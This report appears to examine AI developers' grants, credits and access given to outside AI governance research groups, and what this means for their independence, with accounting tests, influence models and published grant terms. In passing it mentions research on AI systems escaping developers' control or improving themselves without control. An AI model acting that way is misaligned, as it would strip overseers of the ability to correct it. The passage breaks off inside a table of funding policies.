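# Funding and independence in AI developers' grants to outside governance research organisations

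## The parties, the money and the meaning of independence

AI governance research is the study and design of rules, standards and oversight for artificial intelligence. Think tanks, institutes, university groups and other nonprofits carry out much of it. Some of them take money from AI developers, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. Developers often also provide resources these organisations can't buy elsewhere, such as early access to a model or time with the engineers who trained it. In return, developers may get research, feedback on their plans, policy ideas, and some of the credibility that outside scrutiny confers. This raises questions about whether the funder affects the findings and whether anyone else should trust them. Medicine has faced the same questions for decades over drug companies' studies of their own products.

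### Who pays

Money linked to a developer can come from the company itself, from a foundation or fund with close ties to it, or from its employees. Research organisations disagree about which of these count as company money.

In the simplest case, the company funds the research from its own budget. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million and specifies that the money comes from OpenAI Group PBC, the business, not the OpenAI Foundation.

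It is debatable how much that last distinction matters. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the foundation is a nonprofit that controls the business. It has also become a large funder in its own right. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reported that it had promised $1 billion in grants. But much of its wealth is a 26 percent stake in the business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* quotes the nonprofit leader Orson Aguilar, who asked whether this was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.

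Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the fund's stake at about $74 billion in late November 2026, with no timetable yet for paying any of it out.

Employees are the third source. Canelakes reported that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for every one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every one that newer employees pledge, which makes staff giving hard to separate from company giving. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, although the company's stock market filing describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

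Recipients treat employees' gifts differently. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. As of March 2026, several other AI safety nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, had published no policy on such gifts, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

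### Who receives, and what they produce

The recipients do varied work. Some write policy papers for legislators. Others draft technical standards, publish ratings of companies' safety practices, or design ways for the public to help set rules for AI, such as citizens' panels. METR runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Epoch AI's *Funders* describes the organisation as supplying data and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and making no policy recommendations. GovAI, a research centre, works closer to enforcement. Its *Annual Report 2025* covers the centre's frameworks for third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside body checks whether a developer is keeping its own safety commitments.

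A developer's stake in the research it funds depends on the kind of research. A paper on retraining programmes may do the developer no harm whatever it concludes, while an unfavourable evaluation can delay the release of a model.

### Forms of support

An *unrestricted gift* is money that the recipient may spend on any part of its work. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found, treats its primary corporate funding as unrestricted gifts. Its *Transparency and Governance* says this is to keep corporate funders from gaining undue influence over its agenda. A funder can still steer unrestricted gifts towards certain kinds of work when it selects recipients. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reports that recipients could use the money however they chose, but that OpenAI had asked them to apply with projects on AI literacy, civic life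 or economic opportunity.

A *restricted grant* must be spent on a stated purpose. Anthropic's $200 million fund works this way. The company set five research priorities, expects most projects to cost between $5 million and $30 million, and will not directly fund anything below $1 million. It welcomes ambitious proposals outside the five priorities but is less likely to fund them.

Under a *contract*, the payer buys specified work. Accountants have their own test for such an exchange, based on whether the payer receives roughly equal value. Epoch AI lists its contracts separately from its gifts. The contracts include model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, for OpenAI. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that its donors do not subsidise its clients.

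Developers also give support in kind. *API credits* are prepaid use of a developer's models through its application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model. They can be spent only on that developer's own product. When Anthropic began funding economists in 2025, it offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 plus $5,000 in credits, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

*Privileged access* means the use of models, data or documents that are not public. It brings duties, such as confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename.

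*Staff time* covers employees explaining a system, commenting on a draft or working temporarily inside the recipient organisation. Anthropic has put $150 million into Claude Corps, which places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI. The programme serves nonprofits in general and has no particular connection to governance research.

### The same $100,000 under two arrangements

Suppose that an institute wants to study how developers should report serious accidents to regulators, and that a developer offers it $100,000.

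Under a *conventional grant*, the developer sends the money for that purpose. The institute does the study, publishes it and sends the developer a final report. The developer gets no service or data in return and has no continuing role.

In a *two-way relationship*, each side supplies something that the other uses. The developer now gives $70,000 in cash and $30,000 in API credits, which the institute uses to have a model sort thousands of public accident reports. The developer also gives the institute access to its internal accident log and lends it an engineer one day a month. In return, the institute joins a monthly call, sends early findings and briefs the developer's policy staff.

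| Where the $100,000 goes | Conventional grant | Two-way relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' work on the study | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Shared costs such as rent and accounting | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Calls, early findings and briefings for the developer | $0 | $10,000 |
| API credits | $0 | $30,000 |

The two-way study may well be better, since its researchers have read a log that outsiders never see. But the developer learns the results before the public does, and the institute will need the developer's goodwill to see the log again next year. This creates a *renewal incentive*, which is a reason to avoid displeasing a funder whose future money or access the grantee wants. A conventional grant can create one too, but the institute could then replace the developer with any other donor of $100,000, whereas only the developer can give it access to the log.

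American law makes a similar distinction for federal agencies. The United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) requires an agency to use a contract when its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit. When the main purpose is to support a public purpose, the agency uses a grant if it expects no "substantial involvement" in the work and a cooperative agreement if it does. These rules don't bind private companies, but they suggest asking of any payment who mainly benefits and how involved the payer is in the work. The institute's second arrangement looks like a cooperative agreement, and it would become more like a contract if the calls and briefings became the main reason for the payment.

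In practice, programmes often mix the two types. OpenAI's teen development programme funds what the company calls independent research, and its reviewers are to consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not they favour AI companies. OpenAI also requires an interim update, with early findings where appropriate. It may prefer research that involves ChatGPT, and it scores proposals partly on how well they complement its internal research agenda. Its grantees therefore do more than report back at the end, though much less than the institute with its monthly calls.

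### Four kinds of independence

People who call a research organisation independent may mean at least four things.

*Financial* independence can mean taking no money from for-profit organisations or, more loosely, not depending on any single source. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, follows the strict version. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI took the looser view in *On Independence and Influence* (2019). It sought money from five kinds of source, including companies, to avoid depending on any one of them. An organisation can meet the strict version but not the looser one. In its undated statement *Conflict of interest*, GovAI declined donations from for-profit organisations and reported that most of its funding so far had come from one philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Epoch AI accepts developers' money, but about $48 million of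 the roughly $50 million in gifts whose amounts it lists came from Coefficient Giving.

*Editorial* independence is control over what is published, when and in what words. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. If so, and the partner is OpenAI, Epoch AI has editorial independence on that project but not financial independence from OpenAI.

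Independence *over the agenda* concerns which questions get studied. Researchers can lack it even when they have editorial independence. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required applicants to name the OpenAI proposal that their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge", so they could reject the company's ideas but not start from somebody else's. This influence is hard to spot in any single paper, because each one can be entirely honest. It would show only across a whole field, as a shortage of work on topics no developer wanted to fund.

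The fourth kind is independence *in appearance*, which means that a reasonable outsider would believe the work is free of influence. Auditors have long distinguished this from independence in fact. GovAI refused company donations while the chair of its advisory board, Allan Dafoe, worked at the developer DeepMind. That tie involved no donation, but an outsider might fairly ask about it. GovAI disclosed the dual role and asked people with conflicts of interest to withdraw from the decisions concerned. Looser ties can also draw public attack. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, put the word "independent" in quotation marks because of backing from Anthropic's allies, not from Anthropic itself. Such an accusation does not establish that a reasonable outsider would agree, or that anyone altered a finding, but an organisation can still lose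 its audience because of it.

METR shows why the financial test is not enough on its own. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units of text by which developers meter the use of a model) and has access to their systems. A developer could not cut METR's salaries, but by withdrawing the tokens or access it could make some of METR's work slower, more expensive or impossible.

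### Legitimacy

Independence is mainly a property of researchers and their work. *Legitimacy* is the standing that a rule, standard or other governance output has with the people it affects. It depends on who took part in making the output, how they made it and what resulted from it.

Suppose a developer pays for a panel of 100 citizens to draft rules for its chatbot. If the organisers recruit only the chatbot's most enthusiastic users, the panel fails on participation. If they recruit well but the developer picks the expert witnesses and rewrites the draft, it fails on process. If the panel is well chosen and fully controls its text, it still fails on result if the developer never uses the rules or explains why. The researchers who ran that last panel may have had every kind of independence listed above. Three professors with no ties to industry could also write excellent rules that the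 public had no reason to accept as its own.

Developers concede part of this point. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that choices about how to deploy AI and share its benefits "should not be made by technology companies alone". Stanford HAI's 2019 statement has a slightly different emphasis, holding that companies' views deserve fair representation alongside those of their critics because companies will most directly drive the technology's effects on people. So legitimacy does not require excluding developers from the discussion, but it does make their role in choosing the other participants a serious matter.

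### Why the question arises

Much research has a sponsor with an interest in the result. In governance research, the results may also be used to bind, rate or advise the sponsor. Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, recommends that major developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, then pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

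Developers also control much of what the research needs. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that developers' safety arguments for their models increasingly depend on details of how the models were trained. An outside reviewer therefore needs people who understand frontier research, and has to compete with developers' salaries to hire them. The best argument I would expect from a defender of two-way relationships is that a reviewer with no access and no money, though independent, is not much use.

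Refusing developers' money does not make a nonprofit fully independent of them either, because its budget can still grow when their shares rise. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, traced the next wave of philanthropic money for AI safety to the stock market listings of AI companies.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can explain how a payment might change a researcher's choices and when the change would be large, but it cannot show that any researcher behaved that way. Written terms, such as grant agreements and conflict-of-interest policies, establish what each side is allowed to do. They are weaker evidence of what each side actually does, because a funder might never use its right to delay a paper, or might apply pressure that no contract mentions.

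Budgets show how much losing a funder would harm an organisation, but not whether fear of that loss changed what it wrote. A good case report can prove that a funder interfered, or tolerated an unwelcome result, at least once. Case reports do not show how often either happens, and they omit cases that nobody disclosed.

Experiments are the best tool for isolating a cause. A researcher can show two groups of readers the same study with different funders' names on it and attribute any gap in trust to the name. But this doesn't show how funding affects what authors write. Statistical comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored studies do examine authors' real output, often in large numbers. However, they are vulnerable to selection bias, because a company may fund people who already agreed with it and whose work would have looked favourable without the money.

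Comparisons of funding arrangements come closest to the practical decision a funder or grantee faces. They might compare direct payment with payment through an *intermediary*, which takes developers' money and chooses the recipients itself. These comparisons are also prone to selection bias, because organisations that accept strict safeguards were probably more careful to begin with. The largest statistical comparisons come from medicine, and applying their findings to AI policy papers takes judgement, because a medical trial usually has a measurable outcome and a policy paper seldom does.

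## How a two-way relationship works and where influence can enter

OpenAI's policy grants of August 2026 illustrate much of what a developer and the organisations it funds can exchange. OpenAI chose 14 projects to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits, an average of about $71,000 in cash and up to $71,000 in credits per project. A developer can also offer the chance that it will adopt a grantee's proposals. One recipient, the Institute for Security and Technology, plans to write criteria for when companies and governments should step in because an AI system is improving itself without control. Unlike a foundation funding the same work, a developer can use the criteria in its own laboratory, and some researchers may value that prospect more than the cash.

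Grantees also have things to offer. In the table below, any item on the left may go with any item on the right, regardless of row.

| The developer may supply | The grantee may supply |
|---|---|
| Cash | Findings, sometimes before publication |
| API credits | Use of the developer's product, and software built around it |
| Access to models, logs or documents | Feedback on plans and drafts |
| Expert time | Data, such as survey answers |
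| Possible adoption of a proposed rule | Credibility |

Credibility is the hardest of these to value. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that outsiders tend to trust a company's in-house research less than independent work. By supporting academics, a company can appear more legitimate and keep some control over what gets studied. Most of the paper's examples come from social media companies, so it is better evidence of how influence can work in the technology industry than of how common it is in AI governance.

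### When a payment counts as a purchase

American accountants must decide whether a payment to a nonprofit is a gift or a sale. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, clarified the test in a 2018 update, ASU 2018-08. In an exchange transaction, the payer receives "commensurate value", meaning goods or services worth roughly what it paid. If it doesn't, the payment is generally a contribution.

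Drexel University's *Exchange Transactions* reproduces the considerations accountants must weigh when deciding whether a payment is a contribution or an exchange. The type of payer makes no difference, so a company's payment can be a contribution and a charity's can be an exchange. A payment is more likely to be an exchange if both sides intend to trade and agree a price, and more likely to be a contribution if the payer alone decides the amount. It is probably a contribution if a recipient that fails to perform only has to return unspent money, and probably an exchange if the recipient must forfeit more than it was paid.

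Under the FASB's update, value to the payer does not include public benefit, progress on the payer's mission or the good feeling of being a donor. Before the update, many nonprofits did count public benefit, according to KPMG's *FASB clarifies how not-for-profits and others account for grants and similar transactions* (2018). A university with a federal grant for diabetes research might record it as an exchange, on the theory that the government received value when the public's health improved. Some nonprofits applied the same logic to foundation grants, because their work advanced the foundations' missions. Donors give to advance their own purposes, so this reasoning would make nearly every successful grant an exchange, and the FASB rejected it for that reason.

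A contribution may also be *conditional*, meaning that it has both a barrier the recipient must overcome before it is entitled to the money and a right for the donor to take the money back or be released from its promise. A barrier might be a set number of people served, a sum to raise from others, or close limits on how the recipient does the work. A routine annual report is not a barrier, but a requirement that looks easy to meet can still be one. If the wording is ambiguous and the donor can't clear it up, accountants presume that the contribution is conditional, unless the unclear term is unrelated to the grant's purpose. The recipient can't record the money as revenue until it substantially meets the condition.

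Suppose a developer offers $400,000 to the institute that wants to study accident reporting, under one of three agreements. Under the *study grant*, the institute can publish what it likes and keep the rights, but it must report annually and refund any unspent money. The *matched grant* has the same terms, except that the developer owes nothing until the institute has raised $400,000 elsewhere. Under the *testing contract*, the institute tests the developer's own reporting system at a negotiated price, and the developer gets exclusive use of the results for six months. If the institute fails to deliver, it must pay a penalty as well as a refund.

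| | Study grant | Matched grant | Testing contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct value to the developer | Incidental | Incidental | Results worth about what it paid |
| Barrier | None | Raising $400,000 elsewhere | Not relevant |
| Right of return or release | Yes | Yes | Not relevant |
| Result | Unconditional contribution, restricted to the study | Conditional contribution | Exchange |
| When the institute records revenue | At once | When it completes the match | As it does the testing |

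The testing contract resembles Drexel's example of an exchange, a drug trial in which the pharmaceutical company keeps the data and the intellectual property. Seeing results early can also count as value to the sponsor. According to accounting guidance reproduced by PwC, a university may think it gives up little by granting a sponsor "advance and exclusive knowledge" of research outcomes, but that knowledge is often worth what the sponsor paid. The same concern applies to any two-way relationship that includes private briefings. The benefit is probably incidental if the developer sees a public report a week early, but the payment starts to look like a purchase if the developer alone has the findings for six months.

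Based on their published terms, OpenAI's policy grants look like contributions, because OpenAI's call for proposals was for outputs that add to public understanding. The signed agreements would show whether the grants are conditional.

However, the test is a poor guide to influence. It mostly leaves out credibility, since accountants would probably treat a better reputation in Washington as the ordinary satisfaction a donor gets from giving. The study grant is about as pure a contribution as a developer could make, but the recipient could still be open to influence if it badly wants another $400,000 next year. The testing contract is plainly a sale, but it may do little harm if nobody mistakes the results for independent research.

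### Choosing the grantee

A funder can first affect research when it chooses whom to fund. More than 400 people and organisations responded to OpenAI's call, and fewer than 4% received a grant. The recipients include the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, which suggests that party politics did not determine the selection. But a funder can also select for method, temperament or known opinions, and this can skew a field even if every researcher is honest.

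In a hypothetical field, 40 research groups study whether developers' voluntary safety commitments work. Twenty check whether companies adopted the procedures they promised, and 70% of their papers reach favourable conclusions. The other twenty count the accidents that followed, and 30% of their papers are favourable. Both methods are sound, though they measure different things. If each group publishes one paper a year, half of the year's 40 papers are favourable.

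A developer now funds the twenty groups that check procedures, and each of them doubles its output. The field produces 60 papers a year, of which 34 (57%) are favourable. Then suppose universities hire researchers with long publication lists. Over some years, ten of the groups that count accidents close, and ten more funded groups that check procedures replace them. The field now produces 70 papers a year, of which 45 (64%) are favourable, although nobody has changed or hidden a result.

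Philosophers of science call this *industrial selection*. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, used the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industrial selection needs only industry money, a variety of methods and a merit-based system. They also found that independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. The example above suggests one reason, since an independent funder that distributed money in proportion to published papers would send two-thirds of it to the groups the developer had already enlarged.

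*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes industry-funded studies that measured whether a class of heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and found that the drugs worked very well. Later studies, which industry had not funded, counted deaths and showed that the drugs substantially raised the risk of dying.

Concentrated support makes such selection easier. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found that a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the field's years of company funding and collaboration, although this alone does not show that companies chose them for their views. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) recommends that companies fund organisations rather than named researchers, so that the money adds less to any individual's prestige.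 That might slow the cycle of grants and promotions, but a company could still choose organisations whose methods suit it.

### Choosing the question

A funder can also steer research towards true findings that happen to help it. Weatherall and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry's research council supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose important work showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. This helped cigarette makers by giving them another cause of the disease to point to.

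The projects in OpenAI's programme are all tied to the company's own policy proposals and cover jobs, taxes, benefits, energy and biological risks, among other subjects. Judging by their summaries, none focuses mainly on developers' legal liability or the licensing of frontier models. That may reflect what applicants proposed, and one company's grants can't be expected to cover every question. But if several developers chose projects from similar lists, they could all leave out the same subjects.

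Timing and format can have a similar effect. OpenAI asked for "well-defined and answerable questions" and work that would usually take six to twelve months. These requests are reasonable, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that AI research already neglects harms that are hard to measure. It gives the example of language models, which developers can easily train not to make openly prejudiced statements but which still associate different groups of people with different ideas. A six-month project is more likely to detect openly prejudiced statements than these associations.

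Casper and colleagues mainly worry that if companies disclose selectively and fund much of the research, a demand for strong proof before regulating will favour the companies. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests won years of delay this way. The paper also criticises a 2024 article in favour of evidence-based AI policy for not listing company affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Leaving them out of the article was a failure of disclosure, but it does not refute the article's argument, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people with quite different views have made similar calls for evidence-based policy.

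A company can distort what policymakers learn from research without funding any of it. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model in which scientists compare two options, one that works half the time and one that works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. The scientists share all their results, but a propagandist passes on to policymakers only the genuine results in which the worse option happened to do better. In many runs, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Policymakers were less likely to be misled when studies were large, when the options differed more, or when they consulted more scientists. Adding scientists to the field often made matters worse if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more chance results to choose from.

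The model shows how this could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. It also fits surveys and evaluations of AI models better than policy papers, which rarely repeat one measurable test. Still, evidence about AI policy is often thin and ambiguous, and the model's propagandist did best under those conditions.

### Access and review

Once the work begins, a developer that controls the data can influence what researchers can find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a project in which Meta was to give four laboratories data on teenage users, but barred them from requesting the content those users saw. Meta's internal research had already found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for others. Without access to the content, outside researchers could miss such an effect even if they followed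 every rule of good practice.

A company that gives researchers access can also gain a say over the study's design. In a study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics whose two leaders already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed Meta's approval. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". Researchers later learned that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. Evaluators of AI systems would face a similar problem if a developer gave them a model with stricter safeguards than the public version.

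Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accuse Meta of uneven statistical standards. An earlier in-house study of the platform's benefits accepted results with a *p-value* below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 10% of the time. In the election study, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the researchers reported no significant effect. The comparison is a little unfair to the election researchers, because the correction is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, and the criticism applies better to the looser standard in the benefits study.

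Influence can also enter through review before publication. A developer may have good reasons to read a draft, such as protecting security details or correcting mistakes about its systems, but it can benefit from early access even without a veto. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn about a company that gets a "first peek" at the results and then decides whether to continue the collaboration. If it drops the unfavourable projects, the published papers may be misleading as a set even if each one is accurate. Early access also gives the developer time to prepare a rebuttal or lobby against a recommendation. Contracts can limit review rights, for instance by confining the developer's comments to factual errors.

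### The price of an unwelcome finding

The effect of a renewal incentive depends on how much the grantee expects to lose. A simple model puts a figure on it:

*Expected cost = (p₁ − p₂) × V + A*

Here *p₁* is the probability that the developer renews the grant after a welcome finding, *p₂* is the probability after an unwelcome one, *V* is the value of renewal, and *A* is any expected loss of access.

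Suppose an organisation has an annual budget of $2 million, including a one-year grant of $400,000 from a developer, and does not depend on the developer for access. If it puts the chance of renewal at 0.8 after a welcome finding and 0.5 after an unwelcome one, the unwelcome finding reduces its expected funding by 0.3 × $400,000, or $120,000, which is 6% of its budget and perhaps one researcher's job. The probabilities are illustrative. The expected loss depends on what the grantee believes, so a developer that would never punish a critic still creates one if the grantee suspects that it might.

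Losing access can add to the cost. If the finding also raises the chance of losing access to an internal accident log by 0.2, and the organisation values the log at $250,000, *A* is $50,000 and the total is $170,000. METR takes no company cash, so *A* is its whole cost.

Longer grants are a less effective remedy than one might expect. The $120,000 counts only the next year's money, and a lost funder may not return. If each one-year grant has a 0.8 chance of leading to another, the first renewal is worth $400,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64), or $976,000, over three years. An unwelcome finding then costs about $293,000 whenever it comes out. Renewing a three-year grant of the same annual size is worth $1.2 million, so an unwelcome finding just before the renewal decision costs more, at $360,000.

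The benefit of the longer grant comes earlier in its term. Suppose the developer's displeasure halves each year. A finding published a year earlier then costs $180,000, and one published two years earlier costs $90,000. The average over the three years is $210,000, less than $293,000. If the developer never forgets, the longer grant gives no protection. A grant that both sides know to be the last has no renewal incentive, though the grantee may still hope for something else from the developer.

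The number of funders matters in a different way. In the table, the gap for next year's money is again 0.3, and developers are assumed to supply the whole $2 million.

| Funders | Cost if one developer is displeased | Cost if all are displeased |
|---|---|---|
| One giving $2 million | $600,000 (30% of budget) | $600,000 (30%) |
| Five giving $400,000 each | $120,000 (6%) | $600,000 (30%) |
| Ten giving $200,000 each | $60,000 (3%) | $600,000 (30%) |

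Having several developers as funders protects an organisation when it criticises one company's safety tests, but not when it recommends a licensing law that would be costly for all of them. To be protected then, it needs funders with different interests, and a developer's foundation or staff may share the developer's interests.

The model assumes that grantees weigh costs and benefits, which is probably too simple. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) reviews psychological research on doctors who wrongly believed that small gifts from companies did not affect them. A favour seems to create a wish to return it. If the same is true of policy researchers, influence could remain even where the expected cost is zero. The model may also understate the pressure on an organisation with no reserves, since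 losing a fifth of its income at once could force it to close a programme.

### Job moves

Hagendorff and Meding include job offers and consulting work among the sources of industry bias. Unlike grants, these put the cost of an unwelcome finding on the individual. Suppose a policy analyst hopes for a post at a developer that would pay $150,000 a year more for three years. If a critical report lowers the chance of getting it by five percentage points, the analyst's expected loss is 0.05 × $450,000, or $22,500. The loss is the same even if the analyst's employer refuses all company money.

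People move in the other direction too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) note that industry researchers often return to universities after years of publishing with data nobody else had, and may go on to review papers and edit journals. They bring knowledge that outsiders lack, and some become critics of their old employers. The worry is that companies' earlier choices about whom to hire and support shape which methods a field respects, even without misconduct by anyone involved.

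### The case for taking the money

Defenders of developer funding can reply that a developer gains no credibility from a grantee known to be compliant, so it has reason to fund people who will criticise it. OpenAI says it wants independent organisations to challenge assumptions, "including ours". In the model, a developer that meant this would renew almost as readily after an unwelcome finding. If *p₂* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the expected cost would fall from $120,000 to $20,000.

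The argument that a developer benefits from independent criticism is most convincing for faults it can repair. A company would usually like to hear about a weakness in its safeguards before a criminal finds it. It has much less reason to welcome a persuasive case for a law that would cut its profits. It may also gain much of the credibility from a partnership on the day it announces it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "performative collaboration" and cite Social Science One, a data-sharing scheme that Facebook joined after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Researchers in the field saw the scheme partly as a bid for good publicity, and its participants waited almost two years for the data.

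Grantees also have reputations to protect, which should be enough to deter some misconduct. If the $2 million organisation would lose $1 million in future support once exposed, avoiding the $120,000 cost is not worth the risk whenever the chance of exposure exceeds 12%. Inventing data might well carry that much risk, but leaving out a recommendation or choosing a safer topic carries almost none, because outsiders cannot tell it from ordinary judgement. The threat to reputation also depends on readers knowing who paid. Hagendorff and Meding searched more than 10,000 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019 and found that 15% to 20% of the purely academic ones acknowledged industry in some way. Only three of all the papers searched had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

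The strongest argument for these relationships is what researchers lose by refusing them. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject "an absolute firewall", because collaboration can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get and bring their ideas into real products. Refusal also harms the field as a whole, because if the most careful organisations turn developers down, the money and access will go to less careful ones.

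Funding and access can be separated, as METR's arrangement shows, so an organisation that needs a developer's logs doesn't have to accept its grants. Before agreeing to a project, it can also ask the questions that Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest: whether the terms rule out certain study designs, whether the company will see results first, and how anyone could detect errors in data that the company has already processed. Some projects will fail these tests, and a study that can't examine the main harm may be worse than no study if the developer later cites it to reassure people.

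Governments could also make access less dependent on developers' goodwill. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to delay substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces evidence. Their 15 proposals include independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of serious incidents. They answer the objection that this would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding items. They concede that the information might lead to stricter laws later, but see nothing wrong with that if the evidence persuades lawmakers. With public incident reports, the institute could study accidents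 without the developer's private log, although it would still need funding for its researchers.

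## What written terms and policies permit

A written agreement can deny a funder any say over a draft, but it can't stop a grantee from hoping for another grant. The fullest published terms between developers and outside researchers come from evaluators, the organisations that test AI models, so most of the developer agreements discussed below are theirs. Unlike a grant, an assessment agreement provides the developer with a service. The evaluator usually needs confidential material to do the work, so the developer has a better reason to read drafts than it would have with a policy paper.

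### A public grant as a baseline

A government department makes a useful comparison because it has no AI model to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI for the government, runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) pays for some of the projects under its standard contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement*. The programme's other funders may use different terms.

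The recipient can spend the money only on the agreed activities and can't change them, but the department can change both the activities and the size of the grant by giving "reasonable written notice". The department pays after the recipient has done the work and paid the bills. Under the template, the recipient reports every month, and after each review the department may raise or cut the grant, redefine the measures of success or end the agreement.

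Either side can also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). If the recipient defaults, the department can reclaim everything it has paid. Defaults include poor progress, taking money from someone whose activities are likely to damage the department's reputation, and having an employee who brings the department "into disrepute". A cautious grantee might read the disrepute clause as a warning against criticising the government. The department must give the recipient a chance to fix any breach it considers fixable. In a comment left in this part of the published template, a drafter asks whether the text needs changing, so signed agreements may differ.

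A recipient must also declare any outside contribution to the project before using it, and the department can refuse permission at its sole discretion. The department could therefore block an AI developer from adding money to one of these grants. The recipient must have procedures for managing actual or perceived bias.

The terms on publication are more generous. The recipient owns the results, although the department gets a broad licence to use them, and no clause requires the recipient to get its findings approved by the department. For research grants, the recipient can charge the cost of publishing to the grant. The grant can also cover giving evidence to Parliament, but not paid lobbying. The recipient must credit the department and display its logo. "Confidential information" includes anything the parties develop during the work, but the recipient has to keep secret only what belongs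 to the department, which excludes the results.

DSIT's grant, a fairly ordinary public one, lets the funder rewrite the project halfway through and withdraw at six weeks' notice. A fair comparison for developers' terms is a grant like this, rather than one without conditions. DSIT has not reserved a say over what the research concludes, and that is the power to look for in developers' agreements.

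### What recipients will accept

Recipients set their own terms by publishing policies on whose money they take. IAPS's *Governance* bars company money and any other funding that the think tank believes might compromise its intellectual independence.

GovAI's policy is to refuse donations that it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. This would allow it to accept a company donation that it judged harmless. GovAI's *Governance* page, as it stood in December 2025, states that the centre "has never accepted donations from for-profit organisations", but this describes past practice and does not commit GovAI to refusing such donations in future.

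Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, accepts money from developers and their staff within limits. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, is the most detailed of the four in the table. An organisation marked "no stated rule" may still have an unpublished one.

| | Developers' cash | Credits | Employee donations | Editorial control | Recusal | Disclosure |
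|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Refuses it | No stated rule | Takes individual gifts; no stated rule on developers' staff | Refuses funding that might compromise its independence | No stated rule | Gives types of funder |
| GovAI | Had never taken any by December 2025; no outright ban | No stated rule | Takes individual gifts; no stated rule on developers' staff | Refuses donations that might compromise independence or accuracy | People with moderate or strong conflicts stay out of decisions; those with strong ones also withhold opinions | Names its main institutional funders |
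| Partnership on AI | Takes it, mainly as general operating support | No stated rule | No stated rule | Directors don't decide the results of projects | No stated rule | Lists corporate and philanthropic funders |
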